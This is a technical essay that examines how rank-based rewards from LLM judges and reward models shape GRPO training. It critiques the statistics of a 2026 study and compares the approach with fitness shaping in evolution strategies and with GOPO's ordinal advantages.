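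Groupwise ranking beat pointwise judging by 2.4 points, of which 2.1 came from more correct answers and 0.3 from better consistency. WeMath accounted for 1.4 of the 2.4 points, rising from 63.8% to 70.8%. MathVista rose by 3.8 points, and none of the other three benchmarks changed by more than 1.2 points.

WeMath is a risky benchmark to rely on. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) trained the same starting model with GRPO and varied the strength of random noise injected during rollouts. WeMath accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 52.1% across those settings, with no steady trend, and they advise caution about small differences in WeMath scores.

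The two judging methods also differed in ways other than whether the judge saw the rollouts together. Only the groupwise prompt included the reference answer. And as Jia and colleagues define the rewards, the pointwise judge scores failed rollouts too, so a wrong answer with plausible reasoning can earn almost as much as a correct answer with poor reasoning. Under groupwise ranking, a wrong answer always earns 0. This difference might explain why ranking's advantage was mostly in accuracy. A cleaner test would have included the reference answer in both prompts and applied both kinds of judging only to rollouts that passed.

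### The mapping test

Jia and colleagues then kept the training set-up fixed and replaced the pairwise win rate with each of the other three schemes. Reliability-conditioned accuracy ranged from 53.24% to 54.72%, a spread of 1.48 points, and was highest with the pairwise win rate. They conclude that the main gain comes from comparing rollouts as a group, and that the exact mapping from ranks to rewards matters much less once the judge can compare correct rollouts reliably.

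How convincing this is depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Score (%) | Lead of the weakest scheme | Lead of the strongest scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only, end of training | 47.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Verifier only, best checkpoint | 51.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Pointwise judging | 52.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Every scheme beats the final verifier-only policy by 6 or 7 points, a large gain compared with the differences between schemes. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since the verifier-only policy peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 and then declined. Stopping early would have produced a much better policy. The weakest scheme still beats that peak by about 2 points, even though choosing the peak by its test score slightly favors the baseline, so the benefit of judging the reasoning doesn't seem to depend on which scheme is used.

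The benefit of comparing rollouts as a group should be measured against pointwise judging, where a judge also reads the reasoning. Pointwise judging gains 4.9 points over the final verifier-only policy, and groupwise ranking adds another 0.9 to 2.4 points, depending on the scheme. Most of the gain therefore comes from having a judge read the reasoning. The 1.48-point spread between schemes is about as large as the benefit of ranking over scoring, which, taken at face value, suggests that the mapping from ranks to rewards matters roughly as much as groupwise comparison. The best defence of the paper's conclusion is that the spread may be mostly noise.

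### How much of the spread could be chance

A score on 2,500 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If the policy gets a share p of them right, the standard error, which is the typical size of that random variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.547 \times 0.453}{2500}} \approx 0.010$$

or about one percentage point. (Taking account of the fixed 500 questions per benchmark lowers it slightly, to 0.93.) If two policies answered separate sets of 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, about 1.4 points.

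The policies here answered the same questions, which helps. An unusually hard question lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Only the questions that one policy gets right and the other gets wrong contribute, and if d is their share of the test, the standard error of a small difference is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

This gives 1.0 point if the policies disagree on 25% of the questions and 0.63 points if they disagree on 10%. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the policies disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. That also gives about 1 point here. Policies trained from the same starting model on the same data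 may agree more often than Wang's typical pairs, so the true value could be lower.

The gap between the best and worst schemes is 1.48 points. With a standard error of 1 point for the difference between two schemes, that is well short of the 1.96 points researchers conventionally require. Even that threshold is too lenient here, because it applies to two schemes chosen in advance rather than the best and worst of four. If four schemes were equally good and their errors normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be 2.06 times the standard deviation of each score. A standard error of 1 point for a difference corresponds to 0.71 points for each score, so the expected gap is 2.06 × 0.71, or 1.46 points, which is almost exactly the gap observed.

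If the policies disagree on only 10% of the questions, the expected gap falls to 0.9 points. A spread of 1.48 or more would then arise by chance a little under one time in ten, so the evidence for a real difference would be suggestive but still weak.

These results do not show that the schemes are equally good. With a standard error of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the best and worst schemes runs from about −0.5 to 3.4 points. The upper end is larger than the advantage of groupwise ranking over pointwise judging. The experiment rules out a very large effect of how ranks are mapped to rewards in this setting, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to a developer.

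### Training the same policy twice

The calculation so far treats each policy as fixed, but two training runs with the same reward produce different policies because the rollouts, and often the order of the data, vary at random. Jerge and colleagues compared their policies question by question on about 10,000 questions, and note that such tests compare particular checkpoints and don't measure how much a method varies between runs. Measuring that requires repeated runs, and Jia and colleagues report none for the mapping test.

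Other researchers have measured this variation with GRPO. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.44 points over three runs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, averaged over six mathematical benchmarks. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 points for a model of the same size and 0.7 for a smaller one, averaged over five benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best and worst of four runs of the same scheme would differ by about 1 point on average, even on identical questions.

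Those policies solved text problems, so the figures may not transfer exactly. Jerge and colleagues used the same starting model as Jia and colleagues, and the average scores of their two ordinary GRPO runs across five benchmarks differed by only 0.2 points. The same runs differed by 1.6 points on a separate set of 601 geometry questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, describes fine-tuning runs in which the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

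The appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper also contains a hint of how much results may vary by chance. It compares training on ViRL with training on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems. The ViRL run there appears to use the verifier alone, like the baseline in the main experiment, but its reliability-conditioned accuracy is 49.9%, against 47.4% for the baseline, and its inconsistency rate is 8%, against 19%. Jia and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The two runs may have differed in length or some other setting. But if they are repeats of the same recipe, chance alone moved the accuracy by 2.5 points, considerably more than the spread between the four schemes.

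Repeating the comparison of the four schemes a few times would have made its results much more convincing. *The Illusion of Diversity* also trained a modified version of GRPO, using the same three random seeds as for the original. At 7 billion parameters, the modified version was ahead by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. If the pairwise win rate had likewise beaten the weakest scheme by about 1.5 points in each of three runs, its lead would be hard to dismiss.

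As of early December 2026, the mapping test appears to have no later version and no independent replication. The closest result is from *REATS*, in which the reciprocal form outperformed linear and exponential ones. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because the rewards in *REATS* depend on measured errors, not ranks.

### Why this setting may hide differences

Even with many repeats, this experiment would be a weak test of the mapping from ranks to rewards. The judge ranks only the rollouts that passed, at most eight. With fewer than two passes there is no rank score, and with exactly two the schemes can't differ, so a difference requires at least three.

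The four schemes give identical rewards in any group with two or fewer passes, and how often that happens depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 14% of its groups fall in this range. If it solves the problem a quarter of the time, 68% do. Jia and colleagues don't report how many rollouts passed in a typical group. The schemes have the most room to differ when all eight rollouts pass, which happens more often on easy prompts and presumably becomes more common as the policy improves. In groups with three to seven passes, the gap between passing and failing dominates, so the schemes produce nearly the same advantages.

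Ties reduce the differences further. The judge's prompt included an instruction to give equal ranks to solutions that were equally correct and used similar reasoning. If the judge sorts the passing rollouts into only two tiers, sound and flawed, and the tiered, exponential and reciprocal scores all run from 1 to 0, those three schemes assign the same rewards. The pairwise win rate then differs from them only in scale.

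However, a judge that is allowed to tie may rarely do so. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) asked two language models to rank descriptions of simulated moon landings and allowed ties. The stronger model tied only 2.7% of the pairs. Correct solutions to the same problem are probably harder to tell apart than landings, and Jia and colleagues' prompt encourages ties more firmly, but without the actual tie rate it isn't clear how much this matters.

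If there were no ties, the pairwise and tiered schemes would be identical, so any gap between their policies would be noise. The exponential scheme may also have been close to one of the others, so the test may have compared only two distinct shapes.

The choice of measure also matters, because the judge ranked rollouts by rigour, clarity and freedom from error, while reliability-conditioned accuracy measures only whether the answer is right and agrees with the reasoning. Under groupwise ranking with the default mapping, just 1.2% of answers were correct but inconsistent, so a better mapping could barely improve consistency. A scheme that produced more rigorous arguments for the same answers would not score higher.

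The experiment used the same weight on the rank score for every scheme, which could create differences that have nothing to do with shape. The schemes spread the score differently, and its scale matters once it is added to a pass mark, so a scheme might do worse only because its weight was too large or too small. Tuning the weight for each scheme would have separated the effects of shape and scale.

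### Whether ranking made the judge steadier

The paper's conclusion depends on the judge being able to compare correct rollouts reliably. The evidence for this is the stability test mentioned earlier, in which the average variance of a rollout's reward under repeated judging was 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 with groupwise ranking. The corresponding standard deviations, which are in the same units as the rewards, are 0.16 and 0.13.

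The two variances are not directly comparable, even though pointwise scores (0 to 1) and centred rank scores (−0.5 to 0.5) span ranges of the same width. A failed rollout always gets a rank score of exactly 0, so its variance is zero however erratic the judge is. If half of the rollouts failed, the average variance among the ranked ones would be 0.032, which is higher than the pointwise figure. The two would be equal at a pass rate of about 62%. Jia and colleagues don't give the pass rate for this sample, though the starting model answered 49% of the benchmark questions correctly.

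The test supports the claim that this reward is steadier as a whole, because the failed rollouts are part of the training signal and leaving them unjudged removes noise from it. It doesn't establish Jia and colleagues' interpretation, that a judge is steadier when it compares rollouts than when it scores them one at a time. To test that, they would have to compare the variances for the passing rollouts only.

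The effect of noise also depends on the size of the real differences between rollouts. If the pointwise scores of correct rollouts typically differ by 0.1, random variation of 0.16 is larger than the differences themselves. Under the pairwise win rate, the rank scores of four untied rollouts are spaced 0.33 apart, so variation of 0.18 (the square root of 0.032) obscures them less. The variance figures could therefore understate the advantage of ranking. They could also overstate it, because low variance doesn't show that a judge is informative. A judge that put every rollout in the same tier would have zero variance but give the policy nothing to learn from.

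Yu's experiment is better evidence on this point, because each simulated landing had a known true score. Yu measured how often the judges put a pair in the right order, counting a tie as half. The two judges' accuracy was 57% and 55% when they scored each landing separately, and 64% and 66% when they ranked the landings together. Half of the stronger judge's separate scores were tied, which explains much of the difference. But both methods were close to guessing on pairs that were nearly equal in quality, and correct rollouts from one policy may often be nearly equal.

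A judge with more repeatable verdicts doesn't necessarily train a better policy either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies using GRPO with groups of eight and varied how the judge gave its verdicts. In half of their runs the judge was gpt-oss-20b, the model Jia and colleagues used. Verdicts without an explanation were the most repeatable, but they produced the best policy in 3 of 16 comparisons, while verdicts followed by an explanation produced it in 12.

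The stability test also covers only the pairwise win rate. The same rankings would give a different variance under another mapping, because swaps at the top and bottom of a ranking change the rewards by different amounts in each scheme. Jia and colleagues could have checked this by applying the other three formulas to rankings they already had, without training another policy.

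## Evolution strategies: an earlier version of the question

By 2011, fifteen years before Jia and colleagues compared their four schemes, researchers working on evolution strategies had come to a similar view of rank-to-reward mappings. An evolution strategy is a search method that tries random variations of a solution and moves towards the ones that perform best. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. Many modern versions use only the variations' ranks, so they need a rule for turning ranks into numbers. The field also has a mathematical theory of which rule works fastest, and according to that theory the choice can matter a lot.

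### One step of an evolution strategy

Suppose the solution is a neural network with parameters θ. One step works as follows.

1. Draw N random noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N from a normal distribution, scale them by a small number σ, and add each to θ. This gives N slightly different networks, the population.
2. Run every network on the task and record its performance.
3. Rank the networks, and give each a weight w that depends only on its rank.
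4. Move θ by the weighted sum of the noise vectors:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

5. Discard the N networks and start again from the new θ.

Here α is the learning rate. A positive weight moves θ towards a candidate, and a negative weight moves it away.

This is close to a group-based policy update such as GRPO. Both methods draw a group of samples and multiply the direction that would make each sample more likely by a weight. In GRPO, the sample is an answer, and finding the direction takes a backward pass through the network. In an evolution strategy, the sample is a whole parameter vector, and the direction is the noise that produced it, divided by σ.

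GRPO and evolution strategies differ mainly in where the randomness comes from. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt from one model, whereas an evolution strategy compares several models, usually on many prompts at once, so there is one ranking per update instead of one per prompt. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) even removes randomness from the text by always taking the most probable next token, so any difference in score comes from the parameters.

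### Fitness shaping

Researchers in this field refer to performance as fitness and to the conversion of performance into weights as fitness shaping. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use ranks so that any transformation of the fitness that preserves the order leaves the algorithm's behaviour unchanged. Their weight for the candidate at rank k out of λ is

$$u_k = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \ln(\lambda/2+1) - \ln k\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda}\max\left(0,\ \ln(\lambda/2+1) - \ln j\right)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

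The logarithm makes the weights fall steeply at first and then more gently. The maximum gives everything in the bottom half the same weight, and subtracting 1/λ makes the weights add up to zero. For eight candidates, the weights compare with linear ranks like this:

| Rank | Weight from the formula | Formula, standardised | Linear, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 2.19 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
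| 3 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 4 | −0.057 | −0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | −0.125 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| 6 | −0.125 | −0.74 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −0.125 | −0.74 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −0.125 | −0.74 | −1.53 |

The two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.87, so they differ almost as much as the reciprocal and linear schemes do (0.84). Even so, Wierstra and colleagues write that in their experience the choice "has not been crucial to performance", provided that the weights are monotone and depend on ranks instead of raw fitness. They mention linear ranks as one alternative. This single remark comes without side-by-side results, so it is weaker evidence than even the one-run comparison of 2026.

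Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, give some indirect support. They used the same kind of formula to train image classifiers, with populations of up to 200,000. To save time, they split the population among many machines, each of which ranked only its own share. A candidate's weight then depended on which others happened to be on the same machine, but this had "surprisingly little effect" on final performance. Training worked less well when fitness was measured by accuracy on a small batch of images, which can take only a limited number of values, than when it was measured by the probability the network gave to the correct labels. A coarse measure produces ties, and no mapping from ranks to rewards can recover the order of tied candidates.

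### How the weights affect speed

The best-known evolution strategy is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It moves the centre of the search and also learns in which directions to take larger random steps. Its default weight for rank i is ln((λ+1)/2) − ln i in the top half of the population and zero in the bottom half. With eight candidates (λ = 8), the best receives 53% of the total weight, and the next three receive 29%, 14% and 4%.

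*Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019) traces these weights to an analysis that Arnold published in 2006. Arnold calculated the expected progress of a single step on a simple problem, a round bowl with a very large number of dimensions, and derived the weights that maximise it. With those weights, the search is 2.475 times as fast as the best strategy that keeps only its top candidates (roughly 27% of them) and weights them equally.

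Akimoto, Auger and Hansen (2016), in *Quality Gain Analysis of the Weighted Recombination Evolution Strategy*, extended the analysis to stretched bowls and found that the optimal weights stay the same. In the high-dimensional limit, and with the best step size for each set of weights, the expected gain from one step is proportional to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k m_k\right)^2}{2\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where m_k is the average value of the k-th largest of λ draws from a standard normal distribution. The numerator is large when the weights match how much better each rank really is. The denominator is the price of noise. Nearly all of a candidate's random change is irrelevant to its performance, and a large weight on one candidate brings in a lot of that irrelevant change.

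The gain is greatest when the weights are proportional to the m_k, which statisticians call normal scores. For eight candidates, these are 1.42, 0.85, 0.47, 0.15, −0.15, −0.47, −0.85 and −1.42, so half of the optimal weights are negative. Akimoto and colleagues show that strategies without negative weights can reach at most half of the maximum gain, and CMA-ES uses no negative weights when moving the centre.

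Part of the factor of 2.475 is unrelated to the relative sizes of the gaps between ranks. If we subtract the average weight from every candidate in the strategy that rewards the best 27% equally, the formula gives a factor of 1.80 instead. GRPO always makes this subtraction when it standardises, so a fair estimate of the effect of a mapping's shape in GRPO should start from centred weights.

For centred weights, the formula implies that the gain, as a share of the maximum, is the squared correlation between the weights and the normal scores. The first two columns of figures below apply this to several mappings. The last column shows how well each mapping matches the average quality at each rank when quality follows an exponential distribution instead of a normal one, so that most candidates are mediocre and a few are far ahead. That column extends the reasoning beyond the case that Akimoto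 and colleagues proved.

| Weights, after centring | Normal quality, 8 candidates | Normal quality, 64 candidates | Skewed quality, 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Linear | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| Natural Evolution Strategies formula | 77% | 68% | 97% |
| Exponential (γ = 1/2) | 75% | 22% | 96% |
| Reciprocal | 74% | 39% | 95% |
| Winner only | 39% | 9% | 64% |

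With normally distributed quality and eight candidates, the top-heavy mappings lose about a quarter of the possible speed. This slowdown matters, but a developer could easily miss it, since a run that takes a third more steps can still end in the same place. With 64 candidates, the exponential and reciprocal schemes do very badly because they base most of the update on a handful of candidates and waste the rest.

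The ordering reverses when quality is skewed, because the winner is then far ahead of the others and linear ranks understate its lead. The best mapping reproduces the typical differences in quality between ranks, so no mapping is best in general. Developers have a reason to prefer a top-heavy scheme if they know that one answer in eight tends to be brilliant, or a linear scheme if they expect a bell curve. With eight candidates, though, every mapping in the table except "winner only" gets at least 74% of the maximum in both cases.

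These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to language models. The theory assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped objective, an error-free ranking and a step size tuned for each mapping, and it covers only a single step. It also leaves out the adaptation of the noise, which both CMA-ES and most of the algorithms of Wierstra and colleagues rely on. That could be one reason why they found the choice of mapping less important than the theory predicts. An evolution strategy also draws its noise vectors independently, whereas eight answers to the same prompt share much of their wording and reasoning.

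### Why linear ranks lose so little

The linear scheme looks crude beside weights derived from a normal distribution, but the table shows it losing at most a few per cent. The loss has an exact limit. Let Z be a candidate's performance, measured in standard deviations from the average. In a very large population, its normal score is Z itself. Its linear weight is the share of the population that it beats, Φ(Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12. The average of Z times Φ(Z) is 1/(2√π), and the correlation is therefore

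$$\frac{1/(2\sqrt{\pi})}{1/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\pi}} \approx 0.977$$

Squaring this gives 3/π, or 95.5%, so linear ranks reduce the speed by at most about 4.5% in this model. The curve Φ is nearly straight in the middle, where most candidates are, and bends only in the tails, where a small group has few candidates. With eight candidates, the correlation is 0.995.

The result also explains why a developer might see no difference between ranking candidates and standardising their raw scores. If the raw scores follow a bell curve, standardising them gives values close to normal scores, which are almost the same as linear ranks.

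### Ranking selection in genetic algorithms

The same choice arises in genetic algorithms, a related family, where it has larger effects. These algorithms breed each new population from parents chosen at random from the old one. In ranking selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent depends on its rank, falling in equal steps under linear ranking and by a constant factor per rank under exponential ranking.

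With eight candidates and the steepest possible linear rule, the best candidate is chosen as the parent 25% of the time and the worst is never chosen. If performance is normally distributed, the average parent is 0.56 standard deviations better than the population mean. An exponential rule with γ = 1/2 chooses the best candidate 50% of the time, which raises the average parent's advantage to 0.97 standard deviations. The exponential rule therefore improves the population faster at first, but the population also loses variety sooner because half of all parents are copies of one candidate.

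Most of this difference comes from how hard the rules select, not from the shape of the mapping. If γ is 0.73, the average parent is 0.57 standard deviations better, almost the same as under the linear rule. The best candidate is then chosen 29% of the time instead of 25%, and the worst 3% of the time instead of never. Comparisons of linear and exponential ranking therefore mean little unless the two rules select equally hard. In a genetic algorithm, the selection probabilities have to add up to one and can't be negative, so the mapping determines how hard the algorithm selects. An evolution strategy or GRPO has a separate learning rate for that, so the mapping matters less.

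### Ranks as shares of a population

A rule such as "half as much for second place" has an odd feature. Second place out of eight is not very impressive, while second place out of 64 is, yet the rule treats them alike. Ollivier and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, avoid this by defining the mapping on quantiles. They consider the share q of the current population that would beat a candidate, and choose a function w(q) that never increases as q grows. In a sample of N candidates, one that loses to b others gets the weight

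$$\frac{1}{N}\,w\!\left(\frac{b+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

With eight candidates, this evaluates the function at 1/16, 3/16 and so on up to 15/16. With a larger sample, it evaluates the same function at more points, so the mapping stays the same as the group grows. The linear scheme, w(q) = 1 − q, has this property. The reciprocal and exponential schemes lack it because they count places from the top, which is why they do so much worse at 64 candidates than at eight.

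Ollivier and colleagues prefer quantiles to raw values partly because a few extreme values can dominate an average, citing a 1989 paper by Whitley. They also want the algorithm to depend only on comparisons. Earlier researchers had derived their updates from average fitness, then substituted rank weights because this made training more stable. Ollivier and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the rank-weighted update is itself a gradient step. It increases the average of w(q), with q measured against the population at that step.

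The reference population has to stay fixed during each step. If it moved with the candidates, the average of w(q) would never change, just as the pairwise win rates in a group always average one half, and there would be nothing to improve. After each step, the new, better population becomes the reference.

The function w affects what improves as well as how fast. Suppose w is 1 for the best half of the population and 0 for the rest. Ollivier and colleagues proved that the median performance then always rises, in the idealised case of infinitely many samples and infinitely small steps. If w rewards only the top tenth, the guarantee applies instead to the performance level that separates the top tenth from the rest. Neither guarantee covers the average, which could fall while the median rises. This may not matter in a search for one best solution, since the population eventually gathers around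 that solution under either rule. It could matter more for a language model, which keeps producing a range of answers, because its developers care about the bad ones too.

This framework also has a useful rule for ties, which gives each tied candidate the average of the weights it would have received over all possible orders. Akimoto and colleagues use the same rule. Take the ranking {A, B, C} > D, with linear rewards of 1, 0.667, 0.333 and 0 for the four places. A, B and C share the first three rewards and get 0.667 each, which equals their pairwise win rate when a tie counts as half a point. Averaging linear rewards across ties therefore gives the same result as the half-point rule.

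The other schemes could use the same averaging. Under the reciprocal scheme, A, B and C would get 0.48 each instead of the 1 they get when all three count as first. The total reward in a group would then not depend on how many candidates tied, which helps when the rank score is only one part of the reward.

Ollivier and colleagues also consider adding a constant to every weight, which changes how noisy the update is but not its average. The best constant depends on the problem, though they find that in reasonably symmetrical cases the weights should average zero. Centring, which is standard in GRPO, therefore probably matters more than the exact spacing of the ranks.

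### Training language models

Evolution strategies returned to prominence in 2025, when Qiu and colleagues used one to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters, updating every parameter. A population of 30 was enough, although earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the better of two GRPO set-ups.

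Qiu and colleagues standardise the raw scores within each population, as GRPO does. They leave out the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple, but suggest that adding it might improve the results. Most later work also uses standardised scores, including *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes ranking and standardisation as two methods that serve the same purpose.

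Researchers who could use either ranks or scores haven't published a comparison of the two. *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to train models from the pretraining stage. Its code supports linear ranks from −1 to 1 but uses standardised scores by default. The paper lists normalisation among the settings that affect performance, but its reported experiments vary only the population size and the amount of data used to evaluate each candidate. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) tried both raw scores and ranks on standard test functions, but treated the choice as one of several settings to tune and reported only the best combination for each function. A direct test of ranks against standardised scores on a language model still seems to be missing.

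Such a test would probably show little difference, because each candidate's score is an average over many prompts. Averages tend to follow a bell curve, so standardised scores and linear ranks should nearly coincide unless the population contains an outlier. In a population of 30, a single candidate's standardised score can be as high as 5.4, whereas linear ranks never give the winner more than 1.7. Ranks therefore limit an outlier's influence, which would help if its score were a fluke and hurt if it were a real discovery. In GRPO, each reward belongs to one answer and isn't averaged, so skewed rewards should be more common and the choice between ranks and scores should matter more.

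In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with a population of two and a reward for each correct answer. Training with standardised scores collapsed or made the models worse, but training with raw scores improved the same models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on TREC, a question-classification task. With two candidates, standardisation keeps only the order, as it does in GRPO on pairs, so a lead of one correct answer counts as much as a lead of fifty. Ranking would presumably have failed in the same way, because it also discards the size of the gap, which in so small a population is the only sign of how far to trust the comparison.

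## GOPO and Pref-GRPO: replacing reward-model scores with ranks

Replacing reward-model scores with ranks helps only if the distances between the scores are misleading. The relevant experiments keep the same reward model and change only how its scores are processed before the update. Comparing linear with reciprocal ranks can't show whether the distances are misleading, because both schemes discard them.

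### GOPO's advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue for ranks on the grounds that reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons, are more reliable about order than about distance. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), uses the reward model only to sort the rollouts. In a group of G, the rollout at rank ρ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

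The best rollout gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. This is the linear scheme, except that the formula sets the advantage directly, with no GRPO standardisation step afterwards. Choi and colleagues chose these limits to match two standard deviations.

The table compares the methods on a group of eight whose scores follow a bell curve, using the average score at each rank. It shows only the top half because the bottom half is its mirror image.

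| Rank | GRPO on the scores | GRPO on linear ranks | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

As with evolution strategies, switching from bell-curve scores to linear ranks barely alters the pattern. GOPO's advantages are simply 1.31 times the linear ones.

The methods differ more when the scores are uneven. If one rollout scores far above seven nearly equal ones, GRPO gives the winner 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. GOPO gives the winner 2 and spreads the other seven from 1.43 down to −2, even though their scores barely differ. Choi and colleagues consider this a benefit because it amplifies small but reliable differences. Whether small differences are reliable depends on the reward model, and the formula has no rule for ties.

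### What GOPO achieved

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, 128 prompts per step and groups of eight. The tasks were summarising posts (the TL;DR dataset), open-ended chat (UltraChat) and following instructions. Two public reward models, Skywork and QRM, provided the scores.

To compare the policies, Choi and colleagues took GOPO and GRPO checkpoints from the same training step and had GPT-5 choose between their answers. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided. These are GOPO's win rates, averaged over all the checkpoints and sampling temperatures in the paper's tables:

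| Policy | Summarisation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The advantage appears in every cell, but it's modest. Most of the 168 individual win rates are between 0.5 and 0.6, and all are between 0.46 and 0.62. Choi and colleagues write that a policy trained with GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. Their tables don't support this, since 22 of the win rates are below 0.5, 17 of them for chat. Their confidence intervals come from generating answers several times, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

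More strikingly, Choi and colleagues found that GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward (the reward model's average score on held-out prompts) in roughly half the steps. On summarisation, it took 250 of 500 steps for the smallest policy and 100 of 200 for the largest. On chat, the largest policy needed 125 of 200. These early GOPO checkpoints won 50% to 53% of head-to-head comparisons against the final GRPO policies, so the answers were about equally good.

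The smallest policy was also tested on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. At every sampling temperature, GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training. This is useful corroboration because the scoring used no reward model or language-model judge.

### Larger updates

GOPO also takes larger steps, and this could account for some of its speed. Standardisation forces GRPO's squared advantages to average one. GOPO's advantages are G evenly spaced points at a distance of 4/(G−1), so their mean square is

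$$\frac{G^2-1}{12}\left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

| Group size | Mean squared advantage (GRPO = 1) | Typical size of an advantage (GRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 1.38 | 1.17 |

Choi and colleagues derive this ratio themselves. The gradient is the direction in which an update moves the parameters, and part of it is random. Their theorem shows that the expected squared length of this random part is proportional to the mean squared advantage if the rollouts' random contributions are uncorrelated and equally variable. With groups of eight, GOPO's updates therefore contain 1.71 times as much noise by this measure. The useful part of the gradient grows too, because GOPO multiplies every linear advantage by the same 1.31.

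They then connect the size of the gradient to drift. For a small update with learning rate η and gradient g, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} F g$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Because g appears twice, a gradient 1.31 times as long produces about 1.71 times as much divergence. Choi and colleagues accept that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster for this reason, and they show that it did so on summarisation. In their conclusion, they describe the larger gradients as "consistent with faster KL-budget consumption and faster convergence".

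Training of the two larger policies stopped once the GOPO run had drifted as far from the reference model as the smallest policy did in 500 steps. GRPO drifts more slowly, so its run had presumably not reached that limit. Comparing the methods at equal steps therefore lets GOPO move further from the reference model. Choi and colleagues describe drift as a fair budget across different policies, which suggests comparing the methods at equal drift too.

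Larger updates probably don't explain all of GOPO's speedup. If they only moved the policy along the same path 1.31 times as fast, GOPO would need about 76% of GRPO's steps, but it needed 50% to 63% in the three cases above.

The optimiser complicates this estimate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect. But GOPO multiplies only the advantages, which makes the KL penalty about 24% weaker relative to them. A weaker penalty lets the policy stray further from the reference model, where it can reach a higher reward, and sooner. Even with Adam, then, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing scores with ranks.

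The win rates over time are also inconclusive. If GOPO were merely faster, its lead should shrink as GRPO catches up. This happened on summarisation with the 4-billion-parameter policy, where GOPO's average win rate fell from 0.56 in the first 40% of training to 0.50 in the last 30%. With the largest policy, GOPO kept its lead on both tasks until training ended, but GRPO may not have had time to catch up.

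### The missing control

Two additional runs would separate the effects of ranking and update size:

- GOPO with its advantages divided by 1.31, which is ordinary GRPO applied to linear ranks. Any lead over GRPO on the scores would then come from ranking.
- GRPO on the scores with its advantages multiplied by 1.31. If this matched GOPO, ranking would have contributed nothing.

Choi and colleagues report neither. Tuning the learning rate and the KL penalty separately for each method would be better still, because a developer can get larger updates without ranking anything.

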